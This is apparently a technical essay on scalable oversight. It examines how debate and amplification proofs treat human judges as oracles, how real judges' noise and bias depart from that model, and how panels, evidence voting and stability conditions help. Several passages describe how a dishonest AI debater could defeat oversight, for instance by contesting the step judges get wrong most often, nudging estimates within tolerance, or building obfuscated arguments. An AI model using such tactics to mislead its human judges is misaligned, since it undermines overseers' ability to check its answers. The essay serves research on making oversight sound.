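# Making human judges behave more like oracles: panels, argument order, rubrics, training and consistency checks

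## What do debate and amplification assume about the human judge?

Developers train many AI systems by having people compare or rate answers, then training the system towards the answers people prefer. This works less well when the answers are too long or too technical for a person to check. Researchers call the search for better methods scalable oversight. Debate and amplification are two early proposals, both published in 2018 by researchers at OpenAI. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. In amplification, a person is in charge of splitting a hard question into easier ones and combining their answers.

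Computer scientists have since proved that some forms of debate lead to correct answers even when one of the debaters is dishonest. The proofs assume that the judge is an oracle, a black box that answers any question, either with the same answer every time or with a yes at a fixed probability. But people change their minds from one day to the next, the order and wording of the arguments can sway them, and many of them make the same mistakes. Five remedies might help: panels of judges, control over the order of presentation, written rubrics, training in calibration, and checks of a judge's answers against one another. How much each one helps depends on exactly what the proofs assume and how far an unaided person falls short of it.

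### One claim, two procedures

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI system that has written a social science paper that rests on a statistical assumption. A reader wants to know whether the assumption is justified, and would accept it if most of the published papers in the field were sound and supported it. Suppose the field has 99 papers, more than the reader will ever read.

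In a debate, one AI system (the defender) states that 66 of the 99 papers pass this test. The other (the challenger) picks one of the 66 at random and contests only that one. If the original claim is false, at most 49 papers really pass, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are wrong, and a random pick lands on a wrong one about one time in four. The defender must then justify the contested entry by splitting it into smaller claims, say about the quality of the data, the analysis and the inference, and the challenger picks one of these. After a few rounds the dispute has shrunk to a single step, perhaps whether one paragraph in one paper reports what the defender says it reports. A person reads the paragraph and decides, and whoever wins that step wins the debate. A false claim may survive one debate, but it will almost surely be caught if the debate is run many times.

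*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the general form of debate. Two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which they see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The full justification of an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for anyone to read, but the judge sees only one path through it. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

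Amplification would handle the same 99 papers without an opponent. A person asks copies of an AI system whether each paper passes and then combines the answers. The system then learns to reproduce the answers that the person and the copies give together, and the person can use the improved system to take on harder questions in the next round. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The question splits into usefulness, cost and risk, and usefulness splits again into routes, capacity and delays. The person still has to decide how much a faster journey is worth against a cheaper one. So amplification relies on human judgement at every level of the tree of questions, while a debate relies on it mainly at the end of one path.

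### The oracle in the judge's place

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a computer's question in a single step, by unspecified means. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines it as a function O that takes a string of bits z and returns one bit O(z), 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) interprets the computer's program as a plan in ordinary language, and each call to the oracle as a request for human judgement on a particular question.

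Theorists have good reason to treat the judge as an oracle, because nobody can write down human judgement as code. The classic theorems about checking the work of a powerful but untrusted computer apply to tasks with exact definitions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main ones become false once the computation may consult a black box. Setting two untrusted computers against each other avoids this problem. Treating the judge as an oracle also makes human effort easy to count, because each query by the checking side corresponds to one question put to a human rater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a constant number of these queries is enough however long the computation runs. For an AI system that drafts a legal contract, this would mean showing a rater a small, fixed number of sentences, whatever the length of the document.

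The oracle can be deterministic or stochastic. A deterministic oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce the stochastic version to capture the fuzziness of human judgement. It answers each query with an independent random draw, so if the probability of a yes on some question is 0.8, it stays 0.8 regardless of earlier answers.

The debaters may also consult the oracle, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret this access as the AI systems' knowledge of how people would answer. An honest debater can then foresee which step a judge will accept. If the verdict depends on what time of day the judge reads the transcript, the debater can foresee much less.

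The two papers from 2018 do not use the same formal device, but they simplify the person just as much. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with an arbitrary fast algorithm that returns one bit. Christiano and colleagues offer experiments rather than a theorem. In their experiments, a hand-coded algorithm they call the "decomposition oracle" replaced the human and answered between 6,000 and 24,000 calls per task. They say their results are not evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world problems.

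The standard model still treats the human judge as an oracle. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses a stochastic oracle to help settle disputed claims, and Li and colleagues say that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box. They also prove that, on any given problem, no method that uses people only as a black box can do substantially better than theirs. Further progress would therefore require knowing more about how people judge.

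### Four assumptions and the ways people depart from them

Psychology has terms for these departures. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) summarises how they divide it. Level noise is the lasting tendency of some judges to score higher or lower than others, whatever the case. Pattern noise depends on the pairing of judge and case, as when one reviewer is harsh on quantitative proposals and another on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is the difference between one person's verdicts on the same case on different days, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count it as part of pattern noise.

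Judges' errors include bias as well as noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article on radiation treatment for cancer, gives the book's equation: mean squared error = bias² + noise². If a group of judges is off by 3 points on average and scatters around that average by 4, the total is 9 + 16 = 25. Removing all the scatter would still leave 9. Bias in this sense is one form of systematic error, an error that most judges make on the same question. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* makes the same point about courts, where inconsistent decisions show that somebody is wrong, but consistent decisions may be wrong too.

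With these terms it is possible to take the oracle apart.

The oracle model assumes that a judge has either a fixed answer to each question or a fixed probability of giving each answer. Occasion noise, where the same judge answers the same question differently at different times, violates the deterministic version. The stochastic version allows a judge to waver, as long as the probabilities stay the same over time. It also allows people to disagree. If a procedure draws a judge at random from a fixed pool for every question, and 70% of the pool would say yes to a given question, the pool behaves like an oracle that says yes with probability 0.7. Low agreement between judges therefore doesn't by itself refute the model.

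**The judge is not influenced by order, wording or earlier cases.** The definition of O does not require the same answer when a question is reworded or the speakers in a transcript are swapped, because each version is a different string of bits. The assumption enters when a person interprets the theorem and treats the two strings as the same question. It matters because the debaters write the transcript, and a system rewarded for winning has a strong incentive to find the wording that sways the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) predicts that different ways of asking will interact with human biases and yield better or worse answers. Irving and colleagues noted that speaking first might be an advantage or a disadvantage, and that experimenters could measure the effect. Progress on the general problem has been slow. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is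 a human problem*, list "biased and context-sensitive judgement" among five bottlenecks in human supervision and call the properties of these judgements "strikingly under-examined".

If every judge favours the first speaker, judgements of any single transcript share a systematic error. This error looks like noise only when the speaking order varies between judgements.

The proofs assume that the judge's decisions are **independent draws**. They need this because they may guarantee only a modest gap between the honest and the dishonest debater's chances of winning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues widen the gap by repeating the protocol and taking the majority outcome, but repetition adds little if the same quirks affect every run. Level noise, meaning differences in how lenient judges are overall, violates the assumption when one judge decides several claims. Suppose half the judges in a pool accept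 every doubtful claim and the other half accept none, so that each doubtful claim has a 50% chance of passing. Two such claims both pass 25% of the time if a fresh judge is drawn for each, but 50% of the time if one judge decides both. A bad mood that lasts all afternoon also correlates a judge's decisions.

**The judge is rarely wrong.** In the proofs, the oracle is never wrong because its answers define what counts as correct. The theorems therefore promise that a short debate reaches the conclusion that very extensive human checking would have reached, but not that this conclusion is true. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They also describe a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debate narrows to one inference full of unknown words, and they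 leave open whether people can check such a step. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds missing expertise and limited capacity for computation to these concerns. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats some tasks as hard to supervise because human judgement of the results is systematically flawed.

How bad this would be depends on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate would amplify both good and poor judgement, perhaps with a threshold of ability between the two. The article calls this threshold an intuition, and nobody has yet measured where it lies.

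### Five measures

Repeatability is the chance that a question judged twice by the same procedure gets the same verdict. If a judge sees 100 cases twice and decides 82 of them the same way, repeatability is 0.82. This directly tests the assumption that the judge has a fixed answer to each question, but different oracles can produce the same figure. A judge who gives the usual answer with probability 0.9 on every case scores 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and so does a judge who always gives the same answer on 64 cases and tosses a coin on the other 36.

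Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two judges who each say yes to 90 cases in 100 would agree on 82 of them by chance. If they agree on 84, kappa is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. If each had said yes half the time, the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68.

Two datasets show why correcting for chance agreement matters and where it misleads. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports written by AI. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of the 5,651 pairs, but average kappa was only 0.412. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when AI assistants should act on remembered preferences, annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 comparisons, but kappa was 0.000 because nearly all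 the comparisons had the same answer. The sample had too few exceptions to test whether the annotators could agree on one, so the low kappa is not evidence that they judged badly.

For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases. If the variance between cases is 1 and the variance between judges of the same case is 3, the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. It also depends on the sample. Hesselberg and colleagues studied four Norwegian research funders, and the one with the smallest average disagreement also had the lowest intraclass correlation, because its applications all received similar scores.

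The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the order of presentation changes. If a judge sees 100 debates in both orders and picks a different winner in 15, the flip rate is 15%. Experimenters also need to measure how often the judge's verdict changes when the debate is repeated in the same order. If that happens in 10 of 100 debates, the order accounts for only about 5 of the 15 percentage points.

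Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. If a judge is 90% confident in 50 verdicts and gets 40 right, the gap is 10 points. If the same judge is 60% confident in another 50 and gets 30 right, the gap is zero, and the calibration error across all 100 verdicts is 5 points. Good calibration helps to locate wrong answers, though it does not make them rarer. Irving and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge with confidence.

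None of the five shows whether judges make mistakes on the same questions. Finding out requires testing judges on cases with known answers and calculating the correlation between their errors, ρ.

### How unaided judges score

*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reports an older survey in which Rutkow and colleagues gave surgeons 19 surgical cases and later gave them the same cases again. Between 20% and 29% of the answers changed on 8 of the cases, 30% or more changed on another 4, and less than 10% changed on only 2. A stochastic oracle that gives its usual answer 85% of the time would change its answer between two askings about as often as the surgeons did on the typical case. On 8 of 9 control cases, however, more than 95% of the surgeons agreed with one another.

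Court judges rarely see the same case twice, so *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared similar ones among 22,361 bail cases before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Similar cases got the same ruling 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, and about 55% of the time when two magistrates did. Much of the difference came from how magistrates treated particular kinds of defendant. Models fitted to two of the magistrates gave opposite rulings in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or under, which is a very stable form of pattern noise.

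Matched cases differ in ways the records omit, such as how violent an assault was, which makes magistrates look less consistent than they are. But Manchanda and colleagues first removed the roughly 18% of rulings that no simple model could explain, which makes magistrates look more consistent. They also compare their results with a coin toss, which would produce agreement 50% of the time. Magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of the usable cases, so two rulings drawn at random from that pool would agree about 71% of the time. The 76% figure is much less impressive against that baseline.

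Grant reviewers do no better. Across the four Norwegian funders, the intraclass correlation of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, so more than 70% of the variation in scores came from something other than differences between the applications. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application usually received raised the correlation to between 0.50 and 0.65. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that correcting every score for how harsh or lenient its reviewer generally was would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%.

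*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistently people choose between two AI answers, the nearest thing to a debate judge's task. Ten lay participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, with 73.9% for preferences they had first called strong and 58.6% for slight ones. The sample was very small, and the choices were personal tastes with no right answer. Still, the pattern is roughly what a stochastic oracle would produce if its probability of choosing a given answer were near one half on close questions and further from it on clear ones.

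So evaluating any remedy means asking which measure it changes, by how much compared with baselines like these, and whether the proofs depend on that measure. The Harris County magistrates show why the last question matters. If one magistrate heard every bail case, agreement on similar cases might rise from about 55% to about 76%, and defendants' outcomes would depend less on luck. But the rulings would be no more independent of one another than before, and whatever that magistrate gets wrong would affect every defendant.

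## How much inconsistency can the proofs absorb?

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion holds only if every step does. On a perfect day, a judge accepts every sound step. On other days, the chance of accepting each sound step drifts down by 0.1, 1 or 5 percentage points. If the judge had to check all 1,000 steps, they would accept a sound argument 37% of the time with a drift of 0.1 points (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), about once in 23,000 attempts with a drift of 1 point, and practically never with a drift of 5. Real people can be much less consistent than that. On the typical case, the surgeons who judged the same cases twice behaved like an oracle that gives its usual answer only 85% of the time.

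Any proof about debate or amplification must keep the judge's small mistakes from adding up. The strictest proofs assume that the judge never makes mistakes. The others allow some mistakes, but mostly by restricting which arguments qualify.

### One fixed answer to each question

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the simplest protocol, which has three moves. The defender writes out the whole argument, including a prediction of the judge's answer wherever it calls for human judgement. The challenger points to one step. The judge checks that step, using at most one question, and the defender wins if the step is right.

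Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the oracle is deterministic, the honest side always wins this game (their Theorem 5.3). The protocol relies on cross-examination, in which each debater can question separate copies of the other that cannot communicate. A second protocol (Theorem 5.1) does not need cross-examination. The defender describes the state of the computation at its halfway point, the challenger chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this on the chosen half until one step remains. Both protocols need only a constant number of human answers.

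In practice, the three-move protocol tolerates more inconsistency than its assumption suggests. The judge sees one step instead of 1,000, so with a drift of 5 points an honest defender still wins 95% of the time. Running the debate five times and taking the majority outcome raises that to about 99.9% if the errors are independent.

The challenger chooses which step the judge decides, so a dishonest challenger who knows how people judge will pick the one where the judge is most likely to err. The judge's error rate on the worst step therefore matters much more than the average. If 999 steps are obvious and the judge is right only half the time on the remaining one, an honest defender wins only half the time. Repetition doesn't help, because the challenger can pick the same step again. Long arguments about practical matters probably contain at least one such step.

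### One fixed probability for each question

Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle doubtful steps by having the defender predict a probability instead of an answer. In their example, the defender reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, with instructions to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The defender leaves one out and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If the challenger objects, human raters judge the study, and the defender wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. As with any stochastic oracle, the raters may disagree with each other to any extent, provided that each answer is an independent draw and the probability stays the same.

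No finite number of raters can measure a probability exactly, so estimates only have to be close enough, and a dishonest defender can shift every one slightly without being caught. In the 1,000-step argument, shifting each step by 0.1 percentage points lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. More generally, in an argument of T steps, shifts of order 1/T in the oracle's probabilities can add up to a large change in the result.

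Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to computations that are K-Lipschitz (Definition 6.1). A computation M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for any other oracle O′,

max over inputs x of |P(M says yes to x using O) − P(M says yes to x using O′)| < K × max over questions z of |P(O says yes to z) − P(O′ says yes to z)|.

(Strictly, each maximum is a supremum.) If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the conclusion's probability changes by less than Kδ. The 1,000-step chain has a K of about 1,000, which is roughly as bad as possible, because a computation of T steps has a K of at most order T. An argument that needs only a majority of its 1,000 steps to pass is far less fragile. If each step passes with probability 2/3, K is about 5, and the conclusion remains practically certain even if every step's probability drops by 5 percentage points.

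Theorem 6.2 covers any K-Lipschitz computation. A true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 if its defender is honest, and a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5 if its challenger is honest. The number of human answers grows with K², because the permitted error on each step must shrink in proportion to 1/K, and halving the error of an estimated proportion takes four times as many raters. The protocol therefore saves human effort only when K grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, √T is about 32, so a majority argument with a K of 5 is below it, but the chain, with a K of 1,000, is not. The chain's K² is a million, while checking every step once would take only 1,000 answers.

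Even these comparisons leave out the constants, which are very large. In the published protocol, the verifier collects 192 × (150K)² × log 100 answers and rejects the defender's estimate if it is off by 1/(600K) or more. With K = 1, settling a single dispute takes about 20 million answers, at a tolerance of one sixth of a percentage point. A tighter analysis would lower that number, but estimating a proportion near one half with a standard error of a sixth of a percentage point still takes about 90,000 independent answers, so the protocol saves work only for extremely long arguments.

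The same tolerance limits how far the raters may drift. The proof assumes that their probability of giving each answer hasn't changed since the defender learned it. If the share who call the caffeine study flawed falls from 75% to 74% between the defender's training and the dispute, an honest defender loses even with K = 1. A drift of 0.1 percentage points is within the tolerance at K = 1, but not at the chain's K of 1,000. So the stochastic proof still works when a judge's answers vary a great deal, as long as the probability of each answer stays almost fixed.

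This is a problem for legal documents, one of the main motivating examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points to Robert Moses, the unelected New York official who gained great power through a few phrases in laws he drafted. If every passage in a document has to be right, the document is a chain, and its K is close to its length. Showing a rater a handful of sentences per contract is therefore enough when the judge's answers are fixed, but the theorem for stochastic judges doesn't reduce how much the rater has to check.

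*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* keeps the K-Lipschitz condition for its version of this protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions, though later protocols tolerate a limited fraction of wrong answers.

### Arguments that survive small errors

Both protocols with cross-examination require the defender to write out every step in a form that people can judge, and the result may be impossibly long. The alternative is to split a claim into subclaims and expand only the ones in dispute, but a dishonest defender can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Suppose the defender claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The defender divides the possible factors into 1,000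 ranges and claims that each range contains none. The challenger knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but not which one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses this problem by giving the challenger an easier job. One system, the prover, splits the question into subclaims, and the challenger, called the estimator, only has to assign probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, the human judge's answer settles the bet. If one of 1,000 subclaims contains a hidden error, the estimator can give each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover cannot find one for which that probability is far off, so it earns almost nothing.

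A dishonest estimator can do the same to a true argument. If all 1,000 subclaims hold, the estimator can claim that exactly one is false, which would make the conclusion false, and again give each a probability of 99.9%. The honest prover can then show an error of only 0.1 percentage points on any subclaim, so the true argument and the obfuscated one look identical.

An honest prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. An argument is ρ-stable (Definition 5.3) if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are distributed across subclaims. Here ρ is a multiplier, unrelated to the error correlation between judges, which is also written ρ. Li and colleagues show that the multiplier equals a known quantity, fractional block sensitivity,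 so calling it "sensitivity" avoids confusion.

The chain has a sensitivity of 1,000, because errors can fall on exactly one random step each time, so that each step is wrong only 0.1% of the time but the conclusion is always wrong. The earlier claim, supported by 66 of 99 papers, has a sensitivity of about 4, since about a quarter of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it. If only 50 papers supported it, the sensitivity would be 50, since a single bad paper would overturn it.

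With a sensitivity of 4, a judge's drift of 0.1 points on the subclaims can change the conclusion at most 0.4% of the time, even if the errors fall in the worst possible pattern. That limit rises to 4% for a drift of 1 point and 20% for a drift of 5 points. For the chain, a drift of 0.1 points may be enough to change the conclusion every time.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong. That version used a two-part condition, (ε, ρ)-stability, whose mistaken definition limited the errors in conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version instead limits the overall chance of error on each subclaim. The new condition is harder to satisfy because errors on different subclaims may now be correlated in any way.

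These proofs guarantee completeness, meaning that an honest prover with a true claim can win, and soundness, meaning that a dishonest prover with a false claim cannot expect to. Prover-estimator debate needs stability only for completeness. The estimator can defeat any incorrect argument on average, stable or not, with only moderately more computation than the prover uses. People who wrongly believe that an argument is stable therefore lose a true answer rather than accept a false one. That is the safer error, but the stability requirement rules out many correct arguments. For example, a correct 1,000-step mathematical proof is a chain, and splitting it into ten groups of ten groups of ten doesn't make it stable, because each level has a sensitivity of 10 and the three levels multiply to 1,000.

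The paper's example of a workable case is a large software change. The prover supplies many tests rather than defending the code line by line, so that even if the estimator doubts each test, together they still make it likely that the code works.

The human judge's inconsistency also matters in the last round. Theorem 6.1 guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ is the sensitivity and d is the number of levels. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that is 1/256, or about 0.004. A drift in the judge's final answer can change the reward by up to the same amount, so a drift of 0.1 percentage points (0.001) preserves most of the guaranteed reward, but 1 percentage point (0.01) can eliminate it.

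The protocol from Li and colleagues, which settled the dispute over the 99 papers, drops the estimator's probabilities. The challenger may reject any argument whose sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, ρ. Otherwise a subclaim is picked at random, with more weight on those the conclusion depends on most. The pick then has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on an error at each level. With a limit of 4 and three levels, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/64, even if each claim splits into 99 subclaims and the full tree has 970,299 endpoints. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas soundness in prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

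However, their judge is also deterministic, and the protocol depends on repetition. Catching a false claim with 99% probability takes 293 debates at those odds, and an honest defender has to win all of them. If the judge errs 0.1% of the time, the honest defender wins them all 75% of the time. At a 1% error rate that falls to 5%, and at 5% it is practically zero. Repeating debates to catch false claims therefore lets the judge's errors accumulate, which debate was meant to avoid. Counting losses instead of treating one as conclusive might help, but the designers would need to know how often the judge errs on each kind of question.

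### Several pieces of evidence for each step

If stable arguments are rare, it may still be possible to build them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes asking the judge several different questions that bear on each step. Suppose one step is that a clinical trial assigned its patients at random. The judge could be asked whether the trial's registered plan describes random assignment, whether the groups were alike at the start, and whether the people running the trial could have known who would get which treatment. The argument then uses the conclusion that most of the answers support.

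Formally, the problem must be s-supported (Definition 8.1). For every question in the original argument, s other questions must serve as evidence about it. The judge's answer to each of these must match the truth about the original question with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), where n is the size of the problem, even conditional on the judge's answers to the rest. This threshold is only for convenience, and a constant such as 2/3 would work with more pieces of evidence.

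Theorem 8.3 states that if s is large enough, replacing every answer with a majority vote over s pieces of evidence yields an (ε, 1/2)-stable argument with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), and that the new argument almost always reaches the original conclusion. Here s is large enough if it grows like c^d, where the full check takes n^c steps and the argument has d levels.

Voting over evidence is very effective when the errors are independent. If a judge checks all 1,000 steps of the chain with three pieces of evidence for each, the sound argument now survives 99.7% of the time with a drift of 0.1 points, 74% with 1 point, and less than 0.1% with 5 points. With nine pieces per step, it survives a 5-point drift about 97% of the time.

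Voting over evidence addresses a different problem from a panel. Nine judges who all read the same misleading paragraph about the trial may all get it wrong. If one judge instead considers nine separate pieces of evidence, the misleading paragraph affects only one vote, but a judge who is too lenient about research methods may lean the same way on all nine. A panel supports the assumption that a question has a fixed answer, because it averages out differences between judges and between days (less well if their votes are correlated). Voting over evidence supports argument stability, because no single question decides a step.

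Questioning the judge can't confirm that the evidence is independent. According to the paper, s-supportedness "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", and people would need other knowledge, such as what caused each piece of evidence. The judge would have to decide whether nine reports are separate observations or copies of one rumour. Wrongly assuming independence is also more dangerous than a mistake about stability, because the transformed argument may then reach a different conclusion from the original. If it does, the debate will defend the wrong answer even though it is working correctly.

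Theorem 8.3 still uses the two-part notation from before the definition of stability was corrected. Its value of 1/2 is impossible for ρ under the new definition, where any argument whose conclusion can change has a sensitivity of at least 1. Voting also does not make a chain less sensitive under the new definition. Suppose that five of the nine pieces of evidence are wrong in one randomly chosen step out of 1,000. Each piece is then wrong about 0.06% of the time, but the conclusion is always wrong. The sensitivity is therefore 1,800, compared with 1,000 for the plain chain. The figures for three and nine pieces of evidence remain correct for independent errors, but they do not establish the stability that the corrected theorem requires.

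### Redundancy in amplification

Errors accumulate more in amplification than in debate, because amplification uses every answer in the tree. If a person combines ten answers that each have a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad answer spoils the result, the result is bad almost 10% of the time. With a few more levels, failure is nearly certain.

The proposed remedy is reliability amplification. Three copies of the system discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and ties for the most votes are broken at random. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, at least two fail with probability about 3ε², so an error rate of 1% could fall to 0.03%.

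Whether voting can keep errors under control depends on the initial error rate. Suppose that in each round, a vote reduces the error rate from ε to about 3ε², and amplification then multiplies it by ten. An initial rate of 1% falls to about 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two, while an initial rate of 5% rises to about 7% and then 15%. Errors shrink only if the initial rate is below about 3.4%. Larger votes would raise that threshold but require more judgments.

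Engineers have long used this kind of redundancy in computers, running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. This works because the calculation has one correct result, so all the working copies agree. But a question about what to do may have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random, the copies will almost never agree, and a plain majority vote is useless. The good copies have to recognise one another's proposals as good. If they do this only slightly better than chance, the error rate falls by a constant factor instead of to order ε².

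Sequential decisions are harder still, because the copies need a shared plan that still works when one of them fails. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, because a bad copy much cleverer than the other two could steer the vote towards failures too subtle for them to notice. A copy that spends time criticising the others also has less time to think about the question.

The scheme also assumes that failures are rare on every question. If each copy fails 60% of the time on a question, a majority vote of three fails about 65% of the time, so redundancy makes systematic errors slightly worse.

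A little evidence suggests that training itself may absorb some random failures. An independent researcher modified the code from the 2018 amplification experiments so that the overseer sometimes failed, and trained a very small model on easy tasks. The model became more reliable than the overseer it was learning from. Most of the other results either confirmed what the researcher expected or were unusable because of mistakes, and the project ended before the researcher could determine whether amplification needs an explicit reliability step. The overseer was also a program with artificial failures, so the result is only weak evidence about people.

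### What each proof tolerates

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who questions a single AI system and decides whether to accept its answer. Its guarantees depend on two limits for each round, one on how often a check passes a false claim and one on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The theorem therefore accounts for human error directly, but anyone applying it has to supply the limit on that error.

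| Proof or proposal | What it assumes about the answers | What it tolerates | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | The same answer every time | Formally nothing; in practice, occasional independent slips | One doubtful step can defeat an honest debater |
| Stochastic debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Independent draws with a fixed probability | Any amount of noise, but drift only below 1/(600K) | Human answers grow with K²; no saving for chains |
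| Prover-estimator debate, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | A fixed answer in the last round | Errors on subclaims, multiplied by at most ρ per level | True but unstable arguments lose |
| Sensitivity-limited debate, Li and colleagues | The same answer every time | Formally nothing from the judge | About ρ^d debates, each a new chance to slip |
| Voting over evidence, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | Independent errors across s pieces of evidence | Frequent errors, if s is large | Questions to the judge cannot confirm independence |
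| Reliability amplification | Rare, random failures | An error rate ε, reduced at best to order ε² | Makes errors worse where most copies fail |
| Human checks on one AI system, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* | A known limit on human error per round | Errors up to that limit | Each application has to supply the limit |

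## How much inconsistency does voting among several judges remove?

The most obvious way to make verdicts more consistent is to ask several people and go with the majority. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if jurors vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger jury than in a smaller one. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth.

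### Seven judges and one question

Suppose a share p of all possible judges would answer a particular question correctly. A panel of n judges, drawn at random and voting separately, then reaches the right verdict with a probability that Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, write as

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where n is odd and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i judges out of n. With p = 0.7 and seven judges, the chances of four, five, six and seven correct votes are 0.227, 0.318, 0.247 and 0.082, which add up to 0.87. Two such panels agree if both are right or both are wrong, so repeatability is 0.87² + 0.13², or about 0.78. For a single judge it is 0.58.

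| Share of judges who would be right | One judge: accuracy | One judge: repeatability | Seven judges: accuracy | Seven judges: repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.997 | 0.99 |

On a question that most people get wrong, a panel is more consistent than a single judge but also wrong more often. On a close question, a panel hardly helps. If each judge has probability p = 0.55 of being right, a panel needs about 270 judges to be right 95% of the time, compared with about 15 when p = 0.7, because halving the distance between p and one half roughly quadruples the number of judges required.

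A large panel therefore behaves like a fixed oracle whose answer is the majority view of the population that the judges come from. A panel of statisticians may give a different answer from a panel of lay readers. The judges don't need equal skill for this to hold. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) showed that as a jury grows, its probability of being right approaches one if its members' average competence is above one half, and zero if it is below.

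In a debate, panels therefore help least on the doubtful step that a dishonest challenger would pick. If p is 0.5 on that step, seven judges are as unreliable as one, and if p is 0.4, they are less reliable than one.

Majority voting suits the deterministic proofs better than the stochastic version of debate, which needs steady probabilities. On close questions, a vote magnifies small shifts in opinion. If the share of people who would say yes rises from 50% to 51%, the chance that a panel says yes rises by 2.2 percentage points with seven judges and by 13 with 270. (The multiplier at an even split is roughly √(2n/π) for n judges.) A panel of seven dampens such shifts only when about three quarters or more of the population agrees.

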